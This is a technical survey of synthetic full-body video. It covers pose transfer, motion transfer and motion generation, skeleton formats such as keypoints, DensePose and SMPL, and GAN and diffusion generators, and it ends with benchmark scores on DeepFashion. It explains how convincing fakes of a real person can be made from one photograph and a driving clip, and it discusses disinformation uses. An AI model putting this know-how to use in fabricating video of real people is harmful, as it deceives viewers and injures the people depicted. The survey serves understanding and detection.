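# Pose transfer, motion transfer and motion generation: synthetic full-body video and its risks of deception

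## Synthetic video of people, and how software represents a body

Synthetic full-body video shows a person standing, walking, gesturing or dancing in a way that no camera recorded. The software uses neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples. Such a video is a kind of deepfake. Deepfakes are images, videos or sound recordings made or altered with a neural network so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. Brooks, Yuan and colleagues (2022) object in *DeepFake and its Enabling Techniques* that common definitions of the word cover little besides faces. Their review deals with the whole body and sorts the methods into pose transfer (a new still image), motion transfer (a video that copies a recorded movement) and motion generation (a video with new movement generated by the model).

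In a typical case, a user gives the software a photograph of a woman standing in a street and a clip of a stranger dancing in a bedroom. The software returns a video of the woman doing the stranger's dance step for step, in the clothes and street from her photograph. The photograph, called the source image, supplies the appearance, and the clip, called the driving video, supplies the movement. The stranger is called the driver.

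For *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) produced 30,122 clips in roughly this way from full-body portraits, photographs of celebrities and a few hundred dance clips, mostly from TikTok. They assume that someone doing the same to a victim would need little technical skill, since commercial services and free models can generate the video. Most people who build these systems intend them for other uses, such as film production and digital avatars. *Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from the Chinese company Alibaba that runs fast enough for live streaming.

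### Which pixels came from a camera

Two older techniques, face swap and face reenactment, are easy to confuse with full-body synthesis. The simplest way to tell the three apart is by which parts of the picture a camera recorded.

| Technique | Recorded by a camera | Made by the software | Origin of the body's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Body, clothes, background | The face | The person in the footage |
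| Face reenactment of existing footage | Body, clothes, background | Expression and lips, sometimes the turn of the head | The person in the footage |
| Full-body synthesis | Only the still source image | The whole moving person, often the background too | A driver, or the model |

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body in real footage. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) calls the person whose body is shown the host, whose pose, lighting and motion normally stay the same. Face reenactment keeps a person's own face but changes its expression or lip movements. The new expression can come from an actor in another video, and the new lip movements from a sound recording.

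In both cases, the shoulders, the hands and the shadow on the floor come from footage of a real body moving under gravity. In full-body synthesis, the driver is also real, but the result need not contain any of the driver's pixels, and the model has to generate every fold of cloth. Liu and colleagues combined the techniques by running a face reenactment program over some of their full-body fakes, as an attacker might.

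The literature has no settled name for the full-body case. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) calls it body reenactment, *TriDF* (2025) calls it full-body puppetry, and engineers mostly write "character animation" or "human image animation".

### Skeletons: a posture as numbers

A video frame 512 pixels wide and 768 high contains about 1.2 million colour values, very few of which matter to the dance. Most systems therefore first reduce the driver to a skeleton, which here means any simplified description of posture that a model can take as input.

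The commonest skeleton is a set of keypoints, the coordinates of joints and other landmarks. A popular layout has 18 of them (nose, neck, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles). With two coordinates each, a posture comes to 36 numbers per frame. Here are three of the 18 points for an invented dancer raising an arm, counted in pixels from the left and top edges of the picture:

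| Keypoint | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right shoulder | (216, 172) | (216, 172) |
| Right elbow | (170, 150) | (171, 148) |
| Right wrist | (140, 95) | (145, 91) |

Ten seconds of dancing at 30 frames a second is then 10,800 numbers, a tiny file.

Another neural network finds the keypoints. *OpenPose* (Cao, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used program whose network produces one map per joint, with high values wherever that joint probably is. The network also produces a field of small arrows along each limb, which the program uses to match each elbow to the right wrist when several people overlap. The program ran at about 22 frames a second on a machine with a consumer graphics card of the time, so finding keypoints takes little computing power.

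Image-generating networks handle images better than raw coordinates, so engineers usually turn the points back into images. *Everybody Dance Now* (Chan, Ginosar and colleagues, 2018) draws them as coloured stick figures. *PoNA* (2020) uses a separate image for each of the 18 joints, blank except for a soft spot centred on the joint. The spot's value at distance $d$ from the joint is $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, with $\sigma$ set to 6 pixels, so it falls from 1 at the joint to about 0.37 six pixels away. *Toward Accurate and Realistic Outfits Visualization with Attention to Details* (2021) uses a similar scheme and leaves a joint's image empty if the detector missed that joint.

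Chan and colleagues chose keypoints because they preserve the movement while dropping most of what identifies the person moving, although the distances between the points still reveal that person's proportions. Keypoints lose depth, body volume, clothing and most of the face. *Beyond Skeletons* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the detector mistakes a back for a front, misplaces a hidden hand or drops a limb, the error goes straight into the finished video. Even the 68 facial landmarks that some systems add tend to give stiff expressions. Many datasets mark only the ankle, and Cao and colleagues note that without toe and heel keypoints, an animated figure's feet slide across the floor or sink into it.

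The second form, segmentation, gives each pixel of the body a label such as "left forearm" or "sleeve". This keeps outlines that keypoints leave out. As Brooks and colleagues point out, a segmentation map can show that a T-shirt ends halfway down the upper arm and a sweater at the wrist. The training data is expensive because people have to label so many images in such detail. A plain outline also records little about limbs that cross in front of the torso. It includes the driver's build as well as the pose, so Zeng and colleagues, who use body outlines to line up the two people, deliberately blur the edges.

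A dense surface map is more detailed, matching every pixel on a person to a point on a standard 3D body surface. *DensePose* (Güler, Neverova and Kokkinos, 2018) trained a network to do this using 50,000 people whose images annotators had marked by hand. The surface is divided into 24 regions, each with its own grid of coordinates. Because a shoulder blade and a collarbone match different points, the map can follow a dancer who spins. However, it covers only the parts of the body that face the camera, and it keeps the driver's body shape.

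The fullest description is a 3D body model. The standard one is SMPL, which its makers derived from thousands of 3D scans. Loper (2015), in *SMPL*, compares it to a PDF format for bodies. SMPL uses 72 values for the pose (three for the direction the whole body faces and three for the rotation of each of 23 joints) and 10 for the shape (*GenHMR*, 2024). From those 82 values it computes a surface of 6,890 points. The shape values control things like height, fatness and muscle (*SketchBodyNet*, 2023).

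SMPL's main attraction is that it separates pose from shape. Software can combine the dancer's 72 pose values with the photographed woman's ten shape values, and the dance then fits her body, at least in outline. Engineers call this adjustment retargeting, and with keypoints they have to do it by stretching and shifting the stick figure. However, SMPL leaves out clothes, hair and facial expression, and a version with working fingers needs 159 pose values, according to *AMASS* (2019). SMPL also takes more computing than keypoints, and with only one camera the software must partly guess the depth of each limb.

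Some recent systems don't use a skeleton. Wang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both feed the driving video itself to the generator, though Zeng and colleagues first blur out the driver's clothing and hair. This avoids the detector's mistakes but makes the generator's task harder, because the video mixes the driver's movement with the driver's appearance.

### Networks that make the picture

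The skeleton, in any form, contains almost none of what the viewer will see. The generator has to fill in the rest from the source image and from what it learned in training.

The basic design is the encoder-decoder, in which an encoder compresses the source image into a small block of numbers and a decoder expands such a block into a new image. Compression loses detail, such as the print on a shirt. The U-Net, a variant from medical imaging, adds skip connections, which carry detail from each layer of the encoder directly to the matching layer of the decoder. *MsCGAN* (2018), an early system for changing the pose of a photographed person, used skip connections to keep the clothes the same.

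An encoder-decoder that learns only to match the right answer pixel by pixel tends to produce blur. The generative adversarial network, or GAN, attacks that problem with a second network. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, compares the pair to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ makes images, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. In the version for dancing figures, with $x$ a stick figure and $y$ the real frame that belongs to it, both networks train on the quantity

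$$\mathbb{E}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x,G(x)))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The discriminator's training pushes this up and the generator's training pushes it down. Blur is an easy giveaway, so the generator soon stops producing it.

The generator and the discriminator are hard to keep in balance. *Human Motion Video Generation*, a survey by Xue, Luo and colleagues (2025), identifies two weaknesses: low variety in the output, and mode collapse, in which the generator ends up producing only a few images that get past the discriminator.

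A diffusion model has no opponent to balance. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first to get high-quality images from one. Training begins by spoiling good pictures. Take a real image $x_0$, which is a long list of pixel values, and a list $\epsilon$ of random numbers of the same length. The image after $t$ steps of added noise is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{a}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{a}_t}\,\epsilon$$

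Here $\bar{a}_t$ is the product of $(1-\beta)$ over all the steps so far, where $\beta$ sets how much noise each step adds. It starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta$ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, step 100 is 0.95 times the picture plus 0.32 times the noise, and step 500 is 0.28 times the picture plus 0.96 times the noise. By step 1,000 the picture's weight is 0.006, too small for the person to be visible.

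The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict the noise. Training minimises the average squared error of that prediction,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's answer. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, adds back a smaller random amount and repeats until a clean image remains. For a full-body fake the network also receives the source image and the skeleton (or the driving video), so that of all the pictures it could reach it heads for this woman in this posture.

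According to Xue and colleagues, the field moved from GANs to diffusion models because diffusion models cover the variety of their training data better, have a fixed training target, and scale up easily. They are slower, however. A GAN produces an image in one pass, while a typical diffusion system for animating people needs tens of passes, according to Wang and colleagues. Engineers save some of that time by compressing the picture first and running the diffusion on the compressed version, known as the latent. In an example from *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a 256-by-256 image shrinks to a block of 32 by 32 by 4 numbers, about a fiftieth of the original data.

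### From single images to video

A good image generator doesn't automatically make good video. Run it on each frame separately and every frame may look fine, yet a sleeve gets longer and shorter and the stripes on a shirt crawl. What is missing is temporal coherence: consistency from one frame to the next in shape, colour, lighting and movement. (Brooks and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for colour and lighting, and treat the placement of objects separately.)

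Chan and colleagues designed their GAN to produce frames in pairs, so that the video would stay consistent from one frame to the next. The generator took its previous frame as input when making the next, and the discriminator evaluated the two together. This ties each frame to its neighbour, but only weakly to a frame three seconds earlier.

Early diffusion models used a U-Net to predict the noise. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) replaced it with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and found that image quality rose steadily with the computing power used. The resulting diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches and processes each one using information from all the others. For video, as *One-to-All Animation* (2025) describes, the patches come from the whole clip, so the model can refer directly to a sleeve in the first frame when it generates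 the same sleeve in the last. The number of comparisons between patches grows with the square of the number of patches, so a clip twice as long needs four times as many. Much of the engineering in current systems aims to avoid most of those comparisons.

A driving video solves only part of the coherence problem. Its movement is already smooth because it comes from a real body, but neither the video nor the woman's photograph shows the back of her jacket. If the dancer turns round twice, the model has to generate the back of the jacket on the first turn and reproduce it on the second.

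## The division into pose transfer, motion transfer and motion generation

The three-way division began in Brooks's (2022) master's thesis at Santa Clara University, *Full Body Image Animation with Deep Learning*, which surveyed research on animating whole bodies. The review, written with three co-authors, came out later that year. Both abstracts distinguish the three kinds by whether the result moves and whether the user supplies the movement or the model generates it.

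### The definitions

Brooks and colleagues rejected definitions of "deepfake" that cover only faces. They also rejected a much looser definition, "believable media generated by a deep neural network", because it leaves out the human victim. They also thought "believable" was vague. Nobody would mistake an animated George Washington for real footage, but the same technique could animate a realistic Joe Biden.

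They therefore defined a more specific term, synthetic image animation, as using deep neural networks to make a "static source image" move, so as to produce fake pictures or video of a person. Specifying neural networks excludes animation by hand in a program like Photoshop. They included the source image to keep the focus on human victims. Someone fabricating disinformation about a particular woman will normally start from a picture of her, and a system that only produces videos of people who don't exist is little use for that.

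Their three kinds look like this in practice, using the woman photographed in the street from the earlier example:

| Kind | The user supplies | The result | What someone could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose transfer | A photograph and one posture | A still image | The woman with her fist raised, or single frames for a video |
| Motion transfer | A photograph or footage, and a complete movement | A video | The woman doing a stranger's dance |
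| Motion generation | Usually a photograph, often with text or sound, but no movement | A video | The woman walking up to a door and knocking, which nobody acted out |

Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations, but the table has only three. The missing one is a still image whose posture the model chooses. Brooks and colleagues mention one such system under pose transfer, a model that always outputs the person in the same two postures, which it learned in training. A more familiar case in 2026 is a user who gives an image editor a photograph and types "arms raised". Calling this pose transfer too does little harm, since the typed words describe a posture, though vaguely.

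Within the three kinds, Brooks and colleagues sort systems again by what goes in and what comes out:

| Type | Source of the appearance | Source of the pose or movement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton-to-image | A source image | A skeleton | Pose transfer |
| Image-to-image | A source image | A person in another image | Pose transfer |
| Skeleton-to-video | Usually a source image | A moving skeleton | Mostly motion transfer |
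| Video-to-video | Footage of the person | A driving video | Motion transfer |
| Image-to-video | A source image | A driving video, or the model | Motion transfer or motion generation |

This finer sorting is less useful than the three kinds. Skeleton-to-image and image-to-image differ mainly in whether the system includes a pose detector or leaves that step to the user. Image-to-video mixes copied and invented movement, because its definition includes a driving video but Brooks and colleagues also discuss motion generation under it. Their main example of skeleton-to-video, pix2vid, doesn't match its row either. It starts from a single segmentation map, invents the movement, and takes in no information about anyone's appearance, so it counts as motion generation on the two questions above.

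### Where the core definition doesn't fit the kinds

Read literally, the definition of synthetic image animation excludes pose transfer, because a still image has no movement. Brooks and colleagues include it because its techniques also apply to video.

Motion generation, as they define it, may create the person's appearance as well as the movement. The original version of MoCoGAN, one of only two motion generation systems they discuss at any length, created both by learning from a collection of videos and then producing similar new ones. A variant starts from a photograph and generates what happens next, and only this variant meets the core definition.

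Video-to-video systems have the opposite problem. The dancing system by Chan and colleagues had no static source image because it learned a person's appearance from footage of that person. Brooks and colleagues admit that it may seem odd to cover such systems in a review of image animation, but they do so because the methods are similar once a video is broken down into frames.

The stated reason for the requirement applies to filmed victims as much as to photographed ones, and footage shows more of the body. "Pictures or footage of a particular person" would therefore have been a better condition than "a static source image". It would include the video-to-video systems and still exclude the original MoCoGAN. It wouldn't be perfect, because a model that has seen thousands of pictures of a president during training may be able to produce a recognisable likeness from the name alone.

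### Hard cases

A user can make a video by applying pose transfer to every frame of a dance and joining the results. Brooks and colleagues call this the most naïve approach, but accept that it is technically a version of synthetic image animation. It is motion transfer done with a pose transfer tool, because the result moves and the user supplied the dance.

In *ReImagine*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image generator to draw each frame separately, using a front view and a back view of the person and a 3D body model in the right posture. A video diffusion model then adds a little noise to the whole sequence and removes it, which steadies details like wrinkles in clothing. They chose this approach because good footage of the same people from many angles is scarce, while image generators have already learned a lot about how people look.

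Their comparisons show why the smoothing step matters. On a dataset of people filmed from several angles, the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit beat Wan-Animate, the predecessor of Alibaba's Wan-Animate-2, on the quality of individual frames (46 against 59, where lower is better) but did far worse on the quality of the video (1.44 against 0.40). The two-step system scored 36 and 0.28, though it had the advantage of training on data from the same collection.

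*Compact Motion Embeddings for Feed-forward Unified Human Animation* (2026) describes a network that encodes the source image once and then processes each frame of the driving video independently, in a single pass. The same network does pose transfer when given one frame and motion transfer when given a few hundred in order.

Few-shot vid2vid takes a driving video and several example images of each person. Brooks and colleagues write that it doesn't fit completely into any of their classifications, but they put it under video-to-video, reasoning that several images are closer to a sequence of frames than one image is. It is hard to place only among their five types. It is plainly motion transfer, because the result moves and the movement comes from a driving video, and their definition of motion transfer already allows the appearance to come from an image or a video.

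Commercial tools now let users choose how much appearance data to provide. According to Kling AI's *Motion Control* (2026), the Chinese video service Kling needs one image of the character and lets the user add more photographs or a short video of the face. Classifying systems by the amount of this data would be strange, because the same system could change category when a user uploaded another picture.

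An animator can draw a stick figure's movement frame by frame, without a driver or a camera. This is ordinary practice in animation, and *Motion Generation* (Khani, Rampini and colleagues, 2025) lists movement authored by hand among the four common sources of motion data. Brooks and colleagues say that motion transfer requires a driving video, but they also count "skeletal driving videos", such as moving keypoints from an actor in a motion capture suit. The generator receives the same kind of input whether the keypoints came from an actor or an animator, so it makes sense to call both motion transfer, as long as "recorded movement" can include movement that someone has fully specified in advance.

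The division is harder to apply when software generates the skeleton. *Controllable Complex Human Motion Video Generation via Text-to-Skeleton Cascades* (Taghipour, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. The first model converts a sentence such as "a person performs a flying knee punch" into joint coordinates, generating them one number at a time, much as a chatbot generates words. The second model produces the video from that skeleton and a photograph. This second step is motion transfer, but the whole system does motion generation because the user provides only a photograph and a sentence.

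So the answer depends on which parts count as the system. For a question about deception, it makes sense to count everything between the user and the finished video. Taghipour and colleagues split the work for practical reasons. A phrase like "a person performing a backflip" doesn't specify where each joint is at each moment, and making a skeleton sequence by hand takes time and special tools. Users can also edit the intermediate skeleton. If a user corrects half of it by hand, they have supplied half of the movement, and none of the labels fits neatly.

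Kling's tool accepts a written prompt as well as a driving video. By default, the driving video controls the camera and the character's movements, expressions and orientation, and the prompt controls the remaining details. Runway, an American company that offers the same tool, says in its help page *Creating with Kling 3.0 Motion Control* that the prompt is optional and meant for what the other inputs don't capture.

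If the prompt only changes the background, this is still motion transfer. But one of Kling AI's examples uses the prompt to make a corgi run in and circle around a girl's feet. The girl's movement comes from the driving video, while the model generates the dog's. The tool applies the driving video to only one character, so the model would presumably also generate the movement of a second person in the picture. This suggests classifying each moving body separately, since a single video can contain both motion transfer and motion generation.

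Some software can make a person in a photograph speak and gesture to a voice recording. *A Comprehensive Survey on Human Video Generation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that research on generating video from sound has often worked in two stages, from audio to motion and then from motion to video. The recording determines the rhythm and most of the lip movement, but not whether the speaker raises a hand, or which one. The software therefore invents the gestures, so they belong under motion generation, while the lip movement is much closer to being supplied by the input.

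Whether a movement is given or invented is therefore a matter of degree. A driving video specifies almost all of the movement, a voice recording leaves the hand movements open, and a short sentence specifies little beyond the action it names. The names engineers choose don't always show which category a method belongs to. *UniMate* (2026), which animates skeletons of people, animals and objects, includes a procedure called "text-mediated motion transfer". It reduces a movement to a text prompt, from which the model then animates four different skeletons. This is generation by the test used here, because only the description carries over and the model works out the movement afresh each time.

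### Other ways to divide the field

Xue and colleagues sort more than 200 papers by the signal that drives the video. They classify any method that uses audio as audio-driven, whatever else it uses. Of the rest, methods that use text are text-driven, and methods that use only images or video are vision-driven. They rank audio above text because they judge that it has the stronger influence when both are present.

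The rule puts every paper in exactly one class, which matters in a survey of that size. Engineers can also use it to see what kind of training data a method needs. But it gives little information about where the movement came from. Kling's tool with a prompt would count as text-driven even if the prompt only asked for a corgi and didn't describe how it should move. Chan and colleagues' system, which copies a dance step for step, counts as vision-driven, and so would the variant of MoCoGAN that invents movement from a photograph. These are quite different cases for anyone asking what a forger did. Lei and colleagues use a slightly different set of classes (text, audio and pose), and their pose-driven class is closer to motion transfer.

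Xue and colleagues also divide the production of a video into five phases: input, motion planning, video generation, refinement and output. These are steps in making a single video, so they can be used alongside the three kinds, and they help locate faults. If a synthetic speaker gestures on the wrong word, the likely cause is the planning. If the gesture is right but the hand has six fingers, the problem lies in generation or refinement. Whether the motion is given or invented is decided in the planning phase. A driving video leaves the software little to plan, while in Taghipour and colleagues' system the text-to-skeleton model does all the planning.

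Khani and colleagues sort methods by the type of generative model, such as GANs, diffusion models and models that predict one step at a time. They argue that the choice of model affects quality, speed and computing requirements. This classification is useful for someone building a system but hardly helps someone who has only the finished video.

Their survey also uses "motion generation" in a different sense from Brooks and colleagues. In computer graphics, the term usually means producing the movement of a skeleton, without an image of a person. Khani and colleagues describe the typical output as 3D joint trajectories or poses. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2023) also use the term for pose sequences in *Human Motion Generation*, and sort them by whether text, audio or the surrounding scene guides the movement. These movements can then be used in a game, an animated film or a robot.

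The vocabulary for copying a movement differs too. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skeleton-Based Human Animation* (Mourot, Hoyet and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into motion synthesis (making new movement), character control (making a figure respond to a user and its surroundings) and motion editing (changing existing movement). Moving a dance from one character to another is called retargeting, which the survey places under editing. Zhu and colleagues also class retargeting as editing, so they leave it out of their survey.

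| Task | Name in Brooks and colleagues | Usual name in computer graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a skeleton's movement, without pixels | No separate name | Motion generation or motion synthesis |
| Inventing a movement and showing a person doing it | Motion generation | Motion generation, followed by a separate step to make the picture |
| Copying a movement to another body | Motion transfer | Retargeting, a form of motion editing |

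Many papers on "motion generation" describe systems that could not produce a deepfake by themselves, because their output doesn't include anyone's appearance. Xue and colleagues exclude 3D skeletal motion from their survey, and Lei and colleagues distinguish their subject from Zhu and colleagues' on the same basis. A system that turns text into a moving skeleton can still feed a motion transfer system, and together they can make a video of a real person. From here on, "motion generation" means generating video.

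### Does the division still work in 2026?

Most of the systems that Brooks and colleagues reviewed in 2022 performed only one task. They found far more work on motion transfer than on motion generation, which they called an interesting but less researched path. The large video models of 2026 perform both tasks.

*Seedance 2.0* (2026), from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, describes a single model that accepts text and up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. By November, according to Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog*, Seedance 2.5 Flash accepted ten images, five video clips and five audio files. *Archon* (2026) presents one model of digital humans that converts between descriptions, scripts, speech, animation, images and video in any direction. "Create anything from anything" is the slogan on *Gemini Omni*, Google DeepMind's product page for Google's video model.

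Seedance 2.0 does motion transfer when given a photograph and a clip of a dance to imitate, and motion generation when given the same photograph and a sentence instead of the clip. It therefore can't be classified as only a motion transfer model or only a motion generation model.

One reply is that the division now applies to uses rather than models. This is a smaller concession than it seems, because Brooks and colleagues said from the start that they classified studies by inputs and outputs. When each model had a fixed set of inputs, classifying models and classifying uses mostly gave the same result, though even then their distinction based on source images separated two variants of MoCoGAN.

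ByteDance's own testing supports the same conclusion. Its engineers evaluate Seedance 2.0 separately on making videos from text, from an image and from reference material. Their benchmark also tests imitating the motion in a clip separately from preserving a person's appearance. Companies also still offer specialised tools. Runway added Kling 3.0 Motion Control to one of its services in September 2026, when it already offered more general video models.

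The reply only partly defends the division, because a single use can combine motion transfer and motion generation. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest version of Google's model, reports that a reference clip can last up to 3 seconds and the finished video up to 15. For a 15-second video, even if the model copied the clip's movement perfectly, it would have to repeat that movement or generate new movement for the other 12 seconds.

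Seedance 2.0 can also extend existing footage forwards or backwards in time. Someone could take a real recording of a politician leaving a building and have the model generate a continuation. The first seconds would be camera footage and the rest would be motion generation, with a video in place of the source image. Brooks and colleagues' definition of synthetic image animation doesn't cover this case, even though the politician would clearly be a victim.

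The division works if one applies it to a particular person in a particular stretch of video, asking, for example, whether someone supplied a woman's movement during a given five seconds or the model generated it. This means giving up the convenience of one label per system, but it keeps the distinction that matters most to an investigator. If a forger copied the movement from a driving video, there is or was a recording of another person making the same movement, and finding it would be strong evidence of a fake. There is no such recording to look for if the model generated the movement.

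## Pose transfer: the same person in a new posture

A pose transfer model receives a source image $I_s$, a skeleton $P_s$ of the posture the person has in it, and a skeleton $P_t$ of the posture the user wants. It returns

$$\hat{I}_t = G(I_s, P_s, P_t),$$

an image that should show the same person, in the same clothes, in the new posture. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2017) were the first to set this task, in *Pose Guided Person Image Generation*. Their own model did without $P_s$ and had to work out the original posture from the photograph. Later systems generally take all three inputs.

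### Training on pairs of photographs

Engineers train such a model on pairs of photographs that show one person in the same clothes but in different postures. One photograph is the source, and a detector extracts the skeleton from the other, $I_t$. Engineers then train the model to reproduce $I_t$ from only the source and this skeleton. After training, the skeleton can come from anyone.

Clothes shops photograph each outfit from several angles, so most of this research uses fashion pictures. The standard dataset is DeepFashion, whose subset suited to pose transfer has 52,712 images. Ma and colleagues formed 146,680 training pairs from it. *Progressive and Aligned Pose Attention Transfer for Person Image Generation* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used 101,966 pairs for training and 8,570 for testing, and no person appears in both sets. *Pro-Pose* (2025) also tests on 8,570 pairs. The other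 common dataset, Market-1501, has 32,668 surveillance pictures of 1,501 people, at only 128 by 64 pixels.

These datasets limit what a model can learn. DeepFashion has clean backgrounds and few people sitting down. A simpler network that Zhu and colleagues tried for comparison drew seated women with body parts missing.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Zhu and colleagues add three losses together because each corrects something different. The reconstruction loss sums the differences between the output and the real photograph, pixel by pixel:

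$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \hat{I}_t - I_t \rVert_1$$

This gets the posture, the large shapes and the colours right, but it blurs the image and loses detail. Suppose a pale shirt has a thin dark stripe, and the model can predict only a one in four chance that the stripe crosses any given pixel. Pale is then the safest prediction for each pixel, so the stripe disappears. Ma and colleagues also counted errors on the body twice as heavily as errors in the background, because the inputs don't show what was behind the person in the second photograph.

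The perceptual loss compares the two images after both have passed through a network that learned to recognise objects. With $\phi$ for that network's internal responses and $N$ for their number, it is

$$L_{\text{per}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert \phi(\hat{I}_t) - \phi(I_t) \rVert_1$$

Zhu and colleagues take $\phi$ from an early layer, which responds to simple features such as edges and textures. They found that this loss reduced distorted postures and made the pictures look smoother and more natural.

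The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator and pushes the generator towards sharp detail. With this loss alone, the generator could return the source photograph unchanged and still pass as real. Ma and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator the source image alongside each picture it assessed, so that it could learn to reject a plain copy. Zhu and colleagues used two discriminators, one to check that the output shows the same person as the source image and the other to check that it fits the target skeleton. According to Ma and colleagues, giving the reconstruction loss too little weight relative to the adversarial loss produces artefacts, and giving it too much produces blur.

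### Pixels that don't line up

The skip connections of a U-Net keep each detail in its place. This suits a task such as turning a daytime photograph of a street into a night scene, where every building stays where it was, but it causes trouble in pose transfer because parts of the body move. If the woman's arm hangs by her side in the source image and $P_t$ puts it above her head, a skip connection carries the texture of her sleeve to a spot beside her hip, where the new image should show the street.

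Ma and colleagues split the work between two networks. The first, trained only on reconstruction, makes a blurry figure with the right posture and colours. One of its layers connects every part of the picture to every other part, so information about a sleeve can reach the sleeve's new position. The second network receives the blurry figure and the source image, and generates only the difference between that figure and a finished picture, which is easier to learn than a whole picture. Zhu and colleagues counted 437 million adjustable values in the two networks together.

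Deformable GAN, from 2018, works out how each body part has to shift, turn and stretch to get from the source skeleton to the target skeleton. It then moves the network's internal maps of the image to match, as *Enhanced Multi-Scale Cross-Attention for Person Image Generation* (2025) describes. Zhu and colleagues found this method unreliable when the detector misplaces joints, and poor at some rare postures.

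A dense surface map allows finer movement, because the program can look up which pixel of the source image shows the same point of the body as each pixel of the new one. Flow methods instead predict, for every pixel of the new picture, where in the source image to copy from. *Structure-aware Person Image Generation with Pose Decomposition and Semantic Correlation* (2021) describes one such method, ClothFlow, which matches regions of clothing in several stages. Copying can preserve a logo or a print that a network would struggle to redraw, but it can't supply anything the source image doesn't show.

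Zhu and colleagues started from the observation that small changes of posture, such as raising a straight arm a little, are easier to generate than large ones, such as getting a seated person to stand. Their first network passes the image through nine identical blocks, each of which does part of the transfer. In each block, the network uses the skeletons to compute a mask of values between 0 and 1, which strengthens some parts of the image features and weakens others. Only the last block's output becomes a picture, and nothing in the training requires the earlier blocks to represent a half-raised arm, so it is misleading to describe this as generating the motion in between, as Brooks and colleagues do.

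A mask can strengthen a feature but can't move it, so the second version replaced the mask with a table of similarities, $A$. Each row stands for one position in the new posture and each column for one position in the old, and the values in a row add up to 1. The new feature at position $i$ is a weighted average of all the old ones:

$$\hat{F}_i = \sum_j A_{ij} F_j$$

If row $i$ represents the raised wrist, most of its weight should fall on the columns where the wrist was in the source image. For a grid of 64 by 64 positions, the table has almost 17 million entries. The second version still needed only five blocks and 17 million adjustable values, and it made about 59 images a second on one graphics card. In *Exploring Dual-task Correlation for Pose Guided Person Image Generation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022) also trained their network to rebuild the source image in its original posture.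 The input and output pixels line up in that easier task, and the network uses what it learns there to match source and target.

When a model redraws the person and background together, bits of the background can also end up in the person's outline, so some engineers separated the two. *Text Guided Person Image Synthesis* (2019) describes one system that divides the scene into layers and moves the body parts within them, and another that encodes person, background and posture separately before recombining them. The second gave users more control, but Zhu and colleagues note that its picture quality fell.

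The diffusion models that replaced GANs usually keep the idea behind the table $A$ as attention layers, which let each part of the new image draw on any part of the source image. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coarse-to-Fine Latent Diffusion for Pose-Guided Person Image Synthesis*, argue that earlier diffusion methods overfitted because they learned to line up appearance and posture without learning a general representation of the person. Lu and colleagues started from a text-to-image model and replaced the text with a rough description of the person, which a small network extracts from the source image. They add fine texture separately.

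### The best current results

Researchers mostly report three measures. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the output and the real photograph, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures the distance between the two images in the responses of a recognition network, adjusted to match human judgements of similarity, so lower is better. FID compares whole collections. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of a recognition network's responses to the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) pictures, it is

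$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means that the generated pictures are, as a group, more like real ones.

The table gives scores on DeepFashion at 256 by 176 pixels. The figures up to 2024 come from *DAC-Pose* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own system with fourteen earlier ones. The figures for FashionPose come from *FashionPose* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), and those for JCDM come from *Jointly Conditioned Diffusion Model for Multi-View Pose-Guided Person Image Synthesis* (Gong, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

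| System | Year | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable GAN | 2018 | 0.679 | 0.233 | 18.5 |
| PATN, Zhu and colleagues' first version | 2019 | 0.671 | 0.256 | 20.8 |
| DPTN, Zhang and colleagues' system | 2022 | 0.711 | 0.193 | 11.4 |
| PIDM, an early diffusion system | 2023 | 0.731 | 0.168 | 6.4 |
| CFLD, Lu and colleagues' system | 2024 | 0.738 | 0.152 | 6.8 |
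| IMAGPose, another diffusion system | 2024 | 0.756 | 0.128 | 5.9 |
| FashionPose | 2025 | 0.760 | 0.122 | 4.6 |
| JCDM | 2025 | 0.762 | 0.121 | 5.8 |
| DAC-Pose | 2026 | 0.757 | 0.127 | 5.9 |

Yang and colleagues present DAC-Pose as the best system on all three measures, but their comparison leaves out FashionPose and JCDM. With those two included, JCDM has the best SSIM and LPIPS, and FashionPose has the best FID. At 512 by 352 pixels, FashionPose also leads on LPIPS (0.130 against 0.136).

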